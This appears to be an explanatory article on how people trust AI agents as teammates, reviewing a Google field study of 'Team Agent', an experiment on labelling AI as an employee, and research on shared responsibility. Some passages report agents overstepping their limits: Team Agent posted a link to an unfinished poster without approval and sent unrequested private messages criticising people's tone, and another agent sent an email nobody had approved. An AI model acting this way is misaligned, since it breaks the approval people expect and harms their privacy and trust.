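Trust is the willingness to depend on someone who could let you down. *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) uses a common model in which people judge a colleague's ability, integrity and benevolence. With an AI agent, this means judging its competence, discretion and motives in practice.

Trusting an agent's competence means expecting it to do the work correctly. Trusting its discretion means expecting it not to do things people wouldn't have allowed, such as passing on a draft. Trust in its motives is harder to define, since an agent may have none of its own, but its instructions can serve the team, a manager or the company that sells it. In the invoice example, Morgan could read every invoice correctly and still post a supplier's bank details in the wrong channel. The junior clerk could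 trust Morgan's accuracy and discretion and still wonder whether it reports her mistakes to Dana.

Trust helps a team only if it matches how reliable the agent is. People who trust it too much miss its errors, and people who trust it too little redo work that was fine. Suppose Morgan handles 100 invoices a week. It gets 2% of the 90 routine ones wrong, and 30% of the ten on which the price has changed. That makes about five mistakes, three of them on those ten. If a check takes six minutes and always finds the mistake, Dana needs ten hours to check everything. In one hour she can check the ten invoices with changed prices and catch about three mistakes, while ten picked at random would contain about half a mistake on average. To choose those ten, she needs to know that Morgan makes more mistakes when prices change, not just that it is right about 95% of the time.

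### An agent in more than 20 teams

Google's Team Agent worked in more than 20 of the company's teams over five months and wrote over 11,000 messages. It summarised discussions, scheduled meetings and reported software bugs, often without anyone asking. It also sent people private messages about how they communicated. In June and July 2026, Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, most of them software engineers. They chose both fans and critics, so the interviews can't show how common each view was. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less.

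The agent had its own account, and teams could give it the same access as a human colleague. A team administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists it could open by default, and individuals could change its access to their own files. Each team had a separate copy of the agent with its own memory. Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. The agent could start private conversations only with people on a list the team controlled. The developers kept what people told it in private out of its group conversations.

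### Which kind of trust each failure damaged

Sorting the agent's failures by kind of trust, which Qadri and colleagues don't do, helps show why no single fix would have been enough.

The agent's use of old documents damaged trust in its competence. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it quoted outdated or speculative notes as if they were settled. One participant said it talked about them "like it's the law of the land". It also mistook differences between versions of a document for errors and left comments asking people to correct them. One morning, several developers stopped their work to deal with a batch of these comments.

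The agent also tagged a vice-president from the team's part of the company in 16 bugs, though the vice-president had no role in fixing individual bugs. This too was mainly a failure of competence, because the agent didn't understand who did what. A new employee might make the same mistake once, but a colleague would probably correct them before they repeated it many times.

A third incident damaged trust in the agent's discretion. A participant had stored an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was looking good and they would see it soon. The agent then posted the link. It had permission to open the file and had found the right one, so a more accurate search would not have helped. The #NoAgent tag would have prevented this, but only if the participant had anticipated the problem.

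The agent also took a sarcastic joke literally and sent a private message objecting to the joke's language and mood. Misreading the joke showed a lack of competence, but the message also made people wonder why software was monitoring their tone. One participant compared the agent to "big brother", and another felt a need to be positive all the time to avoid complaints. The developers had meant the messages to help people communicate well, but the people who received them still lost trust in the agent's motives because they hadn't asked for coaching.

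Qadri and colleagues note that the agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. They attribute the unease about surveillance to the agent's active part in conversations combined with its persona as a peer. The study can't separate these two causes. An unnamed program that criticised people's jokes might have been just as unwelcome.

The agent also damaged communication in the chat. One participant said that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and stayed silent. A thumbs-up from a person often means that someone has seen the problem, but the team can no longer rely on that meaning once an agent uses the same symbol.

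### A lifesaver, but not a friend

Other experiences were good. When a technical lead asked the agent for interesting design documents, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had missed, and the lead approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to continue in a side thread. It also found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried, though the same participant complained that it had "polluted" documents with misdiagnosed problems.

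People could value the agent's work without accepting its persona. The participant who called it a "lifesaver" also said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human", and wanted no praise or excitement from it. But one team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team trusted the agent more because it was sociable. A few participants wanted the agent to defer to them less and tell them when they were wrong.

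In one team, an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking. It replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer to get such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group, and another participant concluded, "It has a feeling." The message is weak evidence of feelings, because the developers had instructed the agent to behave like a friendly teammate. It also didn't show whether the agent could tell an old document from a new one. A persona can therefore lead people to trust an agent's motives more without giving them better reason to rely on its work.

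### Talking where the agent can't hear

Some people responded to the failures by ignoring the agent, while one said they had to watch everything it did. Another participant described discussing hiring decisions in a chat without the agent, and someone else kept a private chat to preserve some independence. Two participants thought their teams had become less candid or used the main chat less, but Qadri and colleagues did not measure either change.

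Participants worried in particular about the agent's memory. Some teams used one copy of the agent in several channels, including channels reserved for team leads. Participants feared that it would reveal to a channel of 1,500 people something it had learned in a channel of 20. This fear changed where they talked, although they were describing a risk rather than an actual leak.

One participant wanted to tell the agent something in confidence and have it act on this in the group without revealing it, as a good programme manager would. The strict rule on private conversations made that impossible. Loosening the rule would require the agent to judge what it could safely reveal, and another participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes get this wrong.

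Moving conversations to where the agent can't see them may also make it less competent. If a team changes its plan in a private chat, the agent is more likely to quote the old plan. People then have another reason to distrust it and leave it out of the next conversation.

### Consent and autonomy in stages

Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent, rather than having senior management impose one. Participants who felt involved in the decision tended to treat failures as part of an experiment. One compared the agent to a puppy that wasn't trustworthy yet but had potential. Those who felt the agent had been "thrust upon us" were less forgiving.

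This may not show that consent builds trust, because people who came to dislike the agent may have remembered its arrival as more of an imposition than it was. Formal consent was not enough, since every member had signed an agreement before the agent joined, but one participant remembered nobody agreeing to private messages from it. An employee may also sign because everybody else on the team has. A company that wants real consent would have to tell people what the agent will do, including whether it will message them, and let them change their minds later.

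The other main recommendation is to grant autonomy in stages. A team would start with tight limits on the agent's unprompted actions and relax them as the agent proved itself. One participant complained about Team Agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams had already devised their own stages. One treated the agent like a new hire and gave it low-risk tasks in the team's chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

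Giving new employees autonomy in stages makes sense partly because people who do easy tasks well can often learn to do harder ones. Participants found the agent less predictable than a new employee. It could be excellent at debugging and still misunderstand basic social norms, so they could infer little about its skill at one from its success at the other. A team would therefore do better to relax the limits separately for each kind of task. Dana might let Morgan pay routine invoices after 200 correct ones, but still approve every price change herself.

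Teams may also struggle to tell whether an agent has learned from a correction. When one participant asked Team Agent to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant couldn't see whether or where its memory had changed. A team may have to repeat some of the stages after the company replaces the underlying model, since the old model did some of the good work on the agent's record.

Qadri and colleagues did not test either recommendation. A test would need to assign some teams to introduce the agent gradually and others to give it full autonomy at once, then compare how well each team's trust matched the agent's accuracy. Such long-term questions have had little attention. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that most concerned roles and coordination, while few looked at how teams form or improve over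 time.

The agent's developers co-wrote the study, and the researchers who conducted the interviews work for the same company. Those researchers chose the participants and analysed the interviews on their own. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations, and later reviewed the paper. Participants criticised the agent freely, so the arrangement doesn't seem to have suppressed complaints. But the study didn't compare these teams with similar teams that had no agent, so it can't show whether the benefits outweighed the trouble.

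### The email that nobody had approved

A smaller study offers some support for judging an agent task by task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday jobs: looking for a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which version of an assignment to submit. After each job, the students rated the agent on five-point scales.

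The students trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10 on average, and also most wanted it to ask before acting there, at 4.65. They did not react this way to the assignment check, although submitting the wrong file could have hurt their grade. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. This is plausible, but the email was the only one of the five jobs that involved contacting someone else, so anything else unusual about it could explain the result. In the assignment check, the agent only recommended a file, which the student could still look at before submitting anything.

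Students also regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they were satisfied with its work. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". As in the poster incident at Google, the agent did the task well but acted without the approval that people expected it to seek. Showing people the email before sending it would probably solve this, but improving the model's writing wouldn't.

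In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), professional software developers wanted to know whether an agent's action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended on the risk and on their trust in it, but also on how tired or busy they were, so a developer who stops checking an agent hasn't necessarily come to trust it.

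Experience with an agent seems to affect how much freedom people allow it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users were significantly less willing to give an agent access to their data after it had made a mistake. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's data show that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Users seem to grant autonomy in stages, but the product also improved over the same period, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

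People may also adjust quickly to an agent's current behaviour. In Nixon and colleagues' five-week course, students' ratings of the agent's helpfulness followed how it behaved in each session, and their earlier trust in AI did not predict those ratings.

### The same colleague with a different label

None of these studies isolates the effect of knowing that a teammate is an AI, but two experiments by Eleni Georganta and Anna-Sophie Ulfert come closer. Both distinguish cognitive trust, based on a colleague's competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on emotional ties and a belief that the other person cares.

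In the scenario experiment, Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people, most of them students, to imagine organising an author's book tour in a team of five. In the story, the team's data analyst left, and participants read a profile of the replacement. Everyone read the same profile, except that the replacement was described as either a "data analyst" or a "data analyst AI agent".

The other experiment used live teams. In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) had 247 pairs of students plan a fitness app by text chat. In some pairs, one student secretly played an AI. In the others, the student in that role wrote as a person. Both received the same training in how to write messages, so the main planned difference was the label. The table shows average trust in the new or second teammate on five-point scales.

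| Experiment | Cognitive trust in AI | Cognitive trust in human | Affective trust in AI | Affective trust in human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined team | 4.24 | 4.28 | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Live pairs | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.40 | 3.51 |

In the imagined team, only affective trust was significantly lower for the AI, while in the live pairs, only cognitive trust was. The profiles and instructions may explain part of this difference. The profiles in the imagined team described the analyst as skilled, so readers had little reason to doubt the analyst's ability. In the live pairs, everyone had instructions to stick to the facts and avoid emotion, which may have made the human partners seem cold too.

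In the live experiment, the students who played the AI trusted their partners less than their counterparts in all-human pairs did (3.57 compared with 3.85), although they knew their partners were human. Perhaps people wrote more coldly to a supposed AI, or perhaps playing one made students feel less involved. In either case, some of the lost trust may have come from how the conversation went rather than from a prior belief that an AI is less competent.

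Pairs with a supposed AI performed about as well as the others despite the lower trust. Georganta and Ulfert then repeated the experiment with 106 teams of three and found no significant difference in trust. Having a second human teammate might reduce an AI's effect on trust, but the smaller number of teams also made a modest difference harder to detect.

The scenario experiment also found no difference in what Georganta and Ulfert call trust behaviours, but this result deserves little weight. They measured these behaviours with questions such as whether the supervisor or the whole team should divide up the tasks. The average answer was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most people chose the low-trust options whoever their new colleague was.

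*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a later experiment that also found little effect of the label. People played a game in which they chose how much to contribute to their group, and they rated trust and fairness similarly whether one member was labelled "AI" or "human". Those who played with the AI considered it trustworthy and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Feedback was anonymous and covered the whole group, so nobody had to depend on that member's discretion.

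Across these experiments, the label's effect is small enough that an agent's behaviour could easily outweigh it. Higher trust doesn't guarantee good performance, since the spacecraft pilots who came to trust "Alice" more still did worse than all-human teams.

### How one person's opinion spreads

Most people in a team will hear about an agent's mistakes from colleagues before they see many themselves. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) found that how much a human teammate trusted an AI strongly predicted how much the participant trusted it, both in an online experiment and in a second study that observed people's behaviour towards an AI with a physical body. The link disappeared when participants considered that teammate less trustworthy. In the second study, participants and their teammates may also have agreed because they had seen the AI do the same things, so the online experiment is better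 evidence that opinions spread.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, based on interviews with 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team with an AI. Both trust and distrust spread more readily when they came from someone the listener trusted.

Distrust of an AI teammate may spread more easily than trust. In a follow-up laboratory experiment by the same group, *If They Don't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, Why Should We?* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 40 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions. Each team had two people and an AI, and worked with another such team elsewhere in the United States. Distrust spread more easily than trust both within teams and between them. People judged their own team's AI by working with it directly, but their views of the other team's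 AI depended more on negative remarks. They gave more weight to opinions from their own team. The experiment had only about 20 teams, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

A colleague's opinion of an agent can save time, but it often leaves out which task went wrong. Suppose Morgan once confused dollars with euros, and Tom tells the junior clerk only that it is useless. She may start rechecking every invoice, including the routine ones that Morgan almost always gets right. If Tom had said that it struggles with suppliers who bill in dollars, she would know which invoices to check. Praise can mislead in the same way. The engineering lead who shared Team Agent's polite reply gave colleagues a reason to like the agent, but didn't tell them which jobs they could safely leave to it.

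## Do people check an AI employee's work as carefully?

On average, people do check as carefully, at least in the main experiment on the question. Managers found about as many errors in documents attributed to an AI employee as in the same documents attributed to an AI tool. But among managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts, those who believed an AI employee had written the documents found fewer errors, asked for a second reviewer more often and took less responsibility. This group had only about 185 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Economic models suggest that people skip worthwhile checks even when nobody calls the software an employee.

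### Three stories about the same documents

In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues gave 813 managers from their survey five documents with built-in errors and 20 minutes to review them. Finance managers got budget documents and human resources managers got job descriptions. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

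The stories differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves, with a tool they had only recently started using. In the employee version, ALEX-3 had been the manager's direct report for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a subordinate of six months, whatever the label. The experiment tests the label and these other differences together, so it can't show which of them matters.

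When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the drafts, about 76% of the tool group and 89% of the AI employee group answered correctly. Confusion about this would tend to make any effect look smaller.

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager caught, and precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, of which eight are real errors. Recall is 8/20, or 40%, and precision is 8/12, or 67%. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.50 here. A manager who flagged 100 passages and caught all 20 errors would have perfect recall but a lower F1 score, 0.33, because precision would be only 20%.

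The researchers also asked each manager whether they wanted somebody else to review the documents. When the request did not affect the tickets that managers earned in the study, 98% of the managers in the comparison group said yes. The researchers then changed the terms, so that a manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Only about 45% asked on these terms. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

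### Little difference on average

Across all 813 managers, calling the drafter an AI employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to how accurately they checked its work, their requests for priced review or the responsibility they took themselves. The average F1 score, the measure of accuracy, was 0.48 in the tool group and almost the same in the AI employee group, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.04.

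Labeling the work as a human employee's made no difference to average accuracy either. Dunham (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers carefully checked only the human employee's work, but this could be true only of managers whose firms list agents on an organization chart.

The table shows the results for everyone and for those managers. The ranges are approximate 90% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

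| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change with AI employee | Range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | No clear change | 0.44 | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| Asked for priced review | 46% | No clear change | 50% | +22 points | +10 to +34 |
| Responsibility taken by the manager | 59% | No clear change | 51% | −9 points | −17 to −2 |
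| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14% | +3 points (borderline) | 19% | +8 points | +3 to +14 |

The F1 score fell by about 16% from 0.44. Dunham reports the same percentage from the version of the paper published in July 2026. According to Ragnar Heil, who writes about AI agents at work, the newest version by Wiles and colleagues puts the drop in errors detected at 17% and keeps the changes of 22, 9 and 8 points. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives 18% and attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning that the figure applies only to a subgroup. The difference between 16% and 18% is trivial compared with the margin of error, but leaving out the subgroup changes the meaning of the result.

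### About 60 managers in each group

The March 2026 draft doesn't give the size of this subgroup, but its averages imply it. Among managers without agents on a chart, the AI employee label lowered requests for priced review by 3.1 points. Among those with agents on a chart, it raised them by 22.1 points. Across all managers, requests rose by an average of 2.6 points, which implies that the second group made up about 23% of the total (5.7/25.2), or roughly 185 managers, with about 60 for each label. The accuracy results cover slightly fewer, because 100 of the 813 managers submitted no reviewed documents.

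With groups this small, one or two dozen unusually careless or careful people can shift an average noticeably. The true fall in accuracy could be one point or twelve. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because a modest effect reaches statistical significance only when chance enlarges it. The draft's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones and make the results look a little more certain.

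Of the three main findings, the one about requests for review has the strongest statistical support. If the label had the same effect in both kinds of firm, a difference this large between them would occur by chance about four times in 1,000, compared with about three in 100 for accuracy and six in 100 for the responsibility managers took.

The published changes may also be too large for another reason. To make the estimates steadier, Wiles and colleagues assumed that the gap between the tool group and the human employee group was the same whether or not a firm listed agents on a chart. That is not true of responsibility given to the AI system. Managers who believed a person had written the drafts gave it none in either kind of firm, while the tool group gave it 12% in firms without agents on a chart and 19% in firms with them. The assumption lowers the level against which the AI employee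 group is compared, which inflates the increase. Based on the draft's tables, comparing the two AI labels directly would give changes of roughly −5 points in accuracy, +19 in requests for review, −5 in responsibility taken and +6 in responsibility given to the AI. These changes are in the same direction as the published ones, but their sizes are approximate because the draft's models also adjust for other differences between managers.

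### Why only these managers?

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label "AI employee" matters only where it is credible. A manager whose organisation chart includes agents takes the label as a description of who does what, but one who has never seen such a chart may treat it as a figure of speech.

This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign which firms put agents on their org charts. Managers at firms that did were more often at the lower managerial level (43% against 30%), worked for larger companies and used AI more. The researchers found that daily AI use, firm size and working in the technology industry did not produce the same pattern, but the draft reports no such check for seniority. Junior managers may be quicker to ask for a second opinion on anything that looks like a colleague's work.

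The public part of the study's registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the main outcomes as error detection, requests for review, confidence, preferences about how firms should govern AI, and attitudes. It does not mention the division of responsibility or a split by whether agents appear on an organisation chart, though the detailed plan is not public. Heil notes that this split was not the primary one the researchers had registered. This matters because a researcher who can divide a sample in several ways has several chances to find a significant result. A second experiment that recruited only managers with agents on a chart would settle much of the doubt.

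### Passing the buck, or knowing one's limits?

The extra requests for review are usually seen as a way to avoid responsibility. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that the practice amounts to "passing the buck" and creates work for somebody else. The newest version of the paper compares it to hot potato. A second review also leaves a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the blame if an error turns up later.

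But the priced request was a bet on the manager's own performance. Managers who thought they had probably caught fewer than half the errors should have asked for another review, and the average manager caught only 41%. The researchers recorded whether each manager's choice matched their results. In firms with agents on a chart, the AI employee label raised the share of matching choices by about 17 percentage points. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work did worse, but they were better at asking for help when they needed it.

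The second review could make up for the weaker first one if it catches enough of the remaining errors, but the experiment didn't measure this. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the same share that managers in the subgroup caught under the tool label. With that label, the first manager catches 37% of the errors and half the packets go to a second reviewer, so together they catch about 49%. With the AI employee label, the first manager catches 30% and 72% of packets go to a second reviewer, so the total is also about 49%. The firm would catch about the same share of errors but need 172 reviews per 100 packets instead of 150. If the second reviewer is also less careful with an AI employee's work and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to about 45%.

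So the extra requests could be an effective safeguard that creates more work, or they could hide a loss of quality. In the invoice example, much depends on whether the financial controller opens the supplier's letter or assumes Dana already has.

### Does the label make people worry about their jobs?

Rogelberg reports that managers in the randomised experiment's AI employee group were also 7% more worried that AI would replace them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In their own summary of the experiment, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list a loss of professional identity and trust among the results.

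The March draft contradicts this. About 21% of the tool group worried about their job security, and the AI employee label changed that share by less than one percentage point. Worry did not increase significantly even among managers with agents on a chart. The doubts about identity and trust come from the earlier survey and don't appear among the experiment's reported results. The survey asked managers whether the way their company talks about AI made them uncertain about their professional identity or reduced their trust in how the company would use AI. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee tended to agree more.

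BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) supports this explanation, because it links a 13% rise in uncertainty about identity to how leaders had presented AI rather than to the labels used in the experiment. The worries are therefore probably real, but their link to how leaders presented AI is only a correlation. The same managers were more optimistic about AI and keener to adopt it. Leaders who call AI a colleague may unsettle their staff, or they may run companies that are automating faster, which would worry people whatever the software was called.

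A few minutes of reading about ALEX-3 could hardly have changed anyone's professional identity, so the experiment doesn't show that working beside an AI employee for years would be harmless. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the organisation chart was a good way to make people feel replaceable.

Several accounts also report that the label doesn't make people more willing to adopt AI. The draft found no such effect, but 89% of the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for an increase. The label did raise the share of managers comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58%.

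### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues explain their results through the accountability wedge. A manager who used a tool has nobody else to blame for the draft, while a supervisor normally shares the blame with whoever did the job. A human subordinate who takes some of that blame can lose a bonus or improve, but an AI employee can do neither in the ordinary way.

Krass describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake. Another manager told the researchers that when an AI gets something wrong, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles told Dunham that managers feel that checking an AI employee's work is "already not my job", and may assume that their company wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. They don't necessarily think its work is especially good.

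The wedge also separates the right to decide from actual control over the decision, a distinction Wiles and colleagues take from economic theory. Dana keeps the right to approve or reject every invoice, but if she reads only Morgan's summaries, what Morgan includes in them largely determines what she approves.

The evidence fits this explanation without proving it. In the subgroup, the same label lowered both accuracy and the responsibility managers took, but managers answered the question about responsibility only after the review. Those who knew they had rushed the review may have been less inclined to claim it as their own.

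### What a check is worth, and to whom

Shared responsibility could weaken review even among sensible people, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are invented, apart from the shares of responsibility. Suppose 10% of documents contain an error that would cost the firm $1,000 if missed, and a review catches 60% of these errors. Reviewing one document is then worth an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × $1,000 = $60 to the firm.

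Suppose a review is worth $60 to the firm, and a manager cares about the firm's losses only in proportion to how responsible they feel. At 51%, the level in the subgroup's tool group, the review is worth about $31 to the manager. At 42%, nine points lower, it is worth about $25. If the review takes effort that the manager values at $28, a manager at 51% does it, but one at 42% signs without reading, and the firm loses the $60 benefit.

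The calculation also puts the label in proportion. It lowers the value of a review by about $5, but a manager who feels 51% responsible already values it at $29 less than the firm does. Any review that costs between $31 and $60 of effort is worth doing for the firm and not for that manager, even when the software is just a tool. Reviews that cost more than $60 aren't worth doing for anybody, so a company shouldn't treat every skipped check as a failure. (Real managers don't convert survey answers into dollars, and many check work carefully out of professional pride.)

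*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang et al., 2026) models a worker who decides whether to do a task, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker makes the effort, while the institution judges the outcome. In the model, some workers therefore delegate more and check less than the institution would want, even though they reason correctly and AI has improved the basic quality of the work.

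The model also predicts that a tiny difference in how well two people can check may lead one to check and the other to stop altogether. In the example above, with responsibility at 51% and a cost of $28, a manager whose reviews catch 55% of errors gets just over $28 of value from reviewing and reviews every document, while one whose reviews catch 54% gets just under $28 and reviews none. AI would therefore widen the gap between good and poor checkers, and a few people could stop checking completely without this being clear from the average.

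In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), workers delegate blindly as long as the expected loss to the organisation is smaller than the effort they save. If writing a memo by hand takes effort worth $40 to Tom, he hands it to an agent even when its errors will cost the firm $15 on average. Workers delegate too much in more cases when the AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, because its average test score then overstates its reliability in practice. Morgan is an agent of this kind, rarely wrong on routine invoices but often wrong on changed prices.

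The theories and the experiment suggest different causes, and both may operate at once. In Huang and colleagues' model, people check too little because checking takes effort and someone else bears most of the loss. In the experiment, everyone had the same documents and time limit, so any real difference between the groups must come from what they were told about the documents' author. A company that removed every agent from its organisation chart might recover some of the lost accuracy, but its staff would still have an incentive to check too little.

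Survey evidence suggests that many people pass on AI work they haven't properly checked. Confluence (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. The workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week preparing, comparing, checking and repairing AI output, more than they spent using AI to produce work. Yet 69% of the AI users admitted to passing on work that they couldn't explain or, in some cases, believed was wrong. Glean benefits if companies think their present tools waste time, and the 69% includes people who did this only once as well as those who did it habitually. These workers were mostly using AI as a tool, so the problem can occur even when the AI isn't given an employee persona.

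### Giving every agent an owner

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who answers for its work, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and ensuring that requests for another review add to careful checking instead of replacing it. The first recommendation addresses a problem reported in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026), which describes a Wharton business school study in which managers found it unclear who should be held responsible when AI fails.

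The experiment didn't test any of these measures, but it gives some reason to doubt that naming an owner is enough. ALEX-3 already reported to the manager, who had to sign off on its work, yet managers in the subgroup still assigned themselves less than half of the responsibility. An owner probably also needs to know in advance what will happen if an error gets through. The calculation above depends on how much of the $1,000 loss the manager expects to answer for, and listing them in a register may not change that.

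Naming a person as an agent's owner can also be unfair. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) objects that this person may have signed off on a system they didn't design, can't fully inspect and had little power to stop. In September 2026, 72% of an international panel of AI experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. That supports holding people responsible, but not necessarily the employee closest to the agent. An owner should at least be able to restrict the agent's permissions, see its records and switch it off.

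An owner also needs time to check the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) identifies a crucial question: how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Checking all of Morgan's invoices would take Dana ten hours a week, so four such agents would fill her working week. If the company made her the owner of ten, it would have somebody to blame but not much protection from errors.

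### Making a check easier, or harder to skip

Minimum standards work best if they name a specific act. Dana can easily claim that she reviewed an order carefully, but whether she opened the supplier's letter when a price changed is a matter of fact. The agent can make the check easier by putting the relevant line of the letter beside the price on the order. If that cuts the cost of a check from $28 to $10, even a manager who feels only 42% responsible has reason to check. Zercher and colleagues' airline pilot experiment tentatively supports this approach, since teams did better when they had the chatbot's facts in front of them, though they chose whether to ask.

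Charging for further review has a clearer effect, though on a different behaviour. It cut the share of managers who asked for a review by about half, but it didn't make them good judges of when they needed help. Only about 58% of the tool group made the choice that fitted their own results, little better than chance. A company that simply charged departments for second reviews would get fewer of them and might lose some it needed.

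Better feedback could help, because most managers never learn what they missed. A company could borrow the researchers' method and occasionally put a known error into a packet before review, with a safeguard to stop it from going further. Dana might then learn that she catches eight in ten wrong totals but only three in ten outdated prices. The company could also present the same agent as "Morgan" to some reviewers and as "the invoice tool" to others, to see whether the difference found in the experiment appears among its own staff. It should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, both to be fair and to give them a reason to keep looking.

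Dropping the employee label would be easier than any of these measures. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers aren't telling companies to do this, only to expect a change in behaviour and manage it. But if a firm gets little from the label, even weak evidence of harm may be reason enough to call the agent a tool.

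## Do people feel less responsible when they share work with AI?

Sharing a task with a machine can make people less attentive and less honest than when they work alone, even if they say they feel just as responsible. But people who imagine their team has made a harmful mistake accept more blame if their partner is an AI than if it is a human colleague. Both findings can be true because the first compares working with a machine to working alone, while the second compares AI partners with human ones. None of the main experiments used an AI teammate with a persona, so they offer only indirect evidence about such agents.

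### The seizure on the intercom

In 1964, a newspaper wrongly reported that 38 people in New York had seen or heard a murder without helping or calling the police. Commentators blamed indifference. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested another explanation, that people are slower to help when they know others could help.

Researchers asked 72 students, most of them women, to discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned a history of seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Before that voice cut out, 85% of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other student was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

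Darley and Latané give three reasons why responsibility becomes diffuse in a group. Everyone present shares the duty to help, and everyone shares the blame if nobody helps. A listener who can't see the others may also assume that one of them has already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent, and many had trembling hands. Students who believed others were listening said this hadn't affected what they did, so asking people how responsible they feel may not reveal the effect.

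A victim can be about as likely to get help eventually from a larger group as from one person. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of going for help in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, about the same as for a single listener. The main disadvantage of the larger group is delay. After 45 seconds, about half of the single listeners had gone for help, while by Darley and Latané's calculation a victim with five listeners would still have had no help.

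### Working less hard in a group

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Sound pressure per person was 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in groups of four and 40% in groups of six. Some of this loss came from poor coordination, because people don't all peak at the same moment and sound waves can partly cancel out.

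Latané and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that removed this problem. Blindfolded people pulled a rope alone but believed others were pulling with them. They pulled at 90% of their solo strength with one imaginary partner and at 85% with two or more.

Feeling less responsible for shared work (diffusion of responsibility) can lead people to put less effort into it (loafing). *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites an experiment with 32 brainstorming teams in which diffusion of responsibility partly explained why people loafed more in larger and more dispersed teams.

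### Does an AI agent count as somebody else?

Darley and Latané's reasons apply to any other party, human or not, that can act, take some of the blame, or seem to be acting already. An AI agent can clearly act. It can also seem to be acting already, as in the confusion over Team Agent's reactions at Google, when colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with a request.

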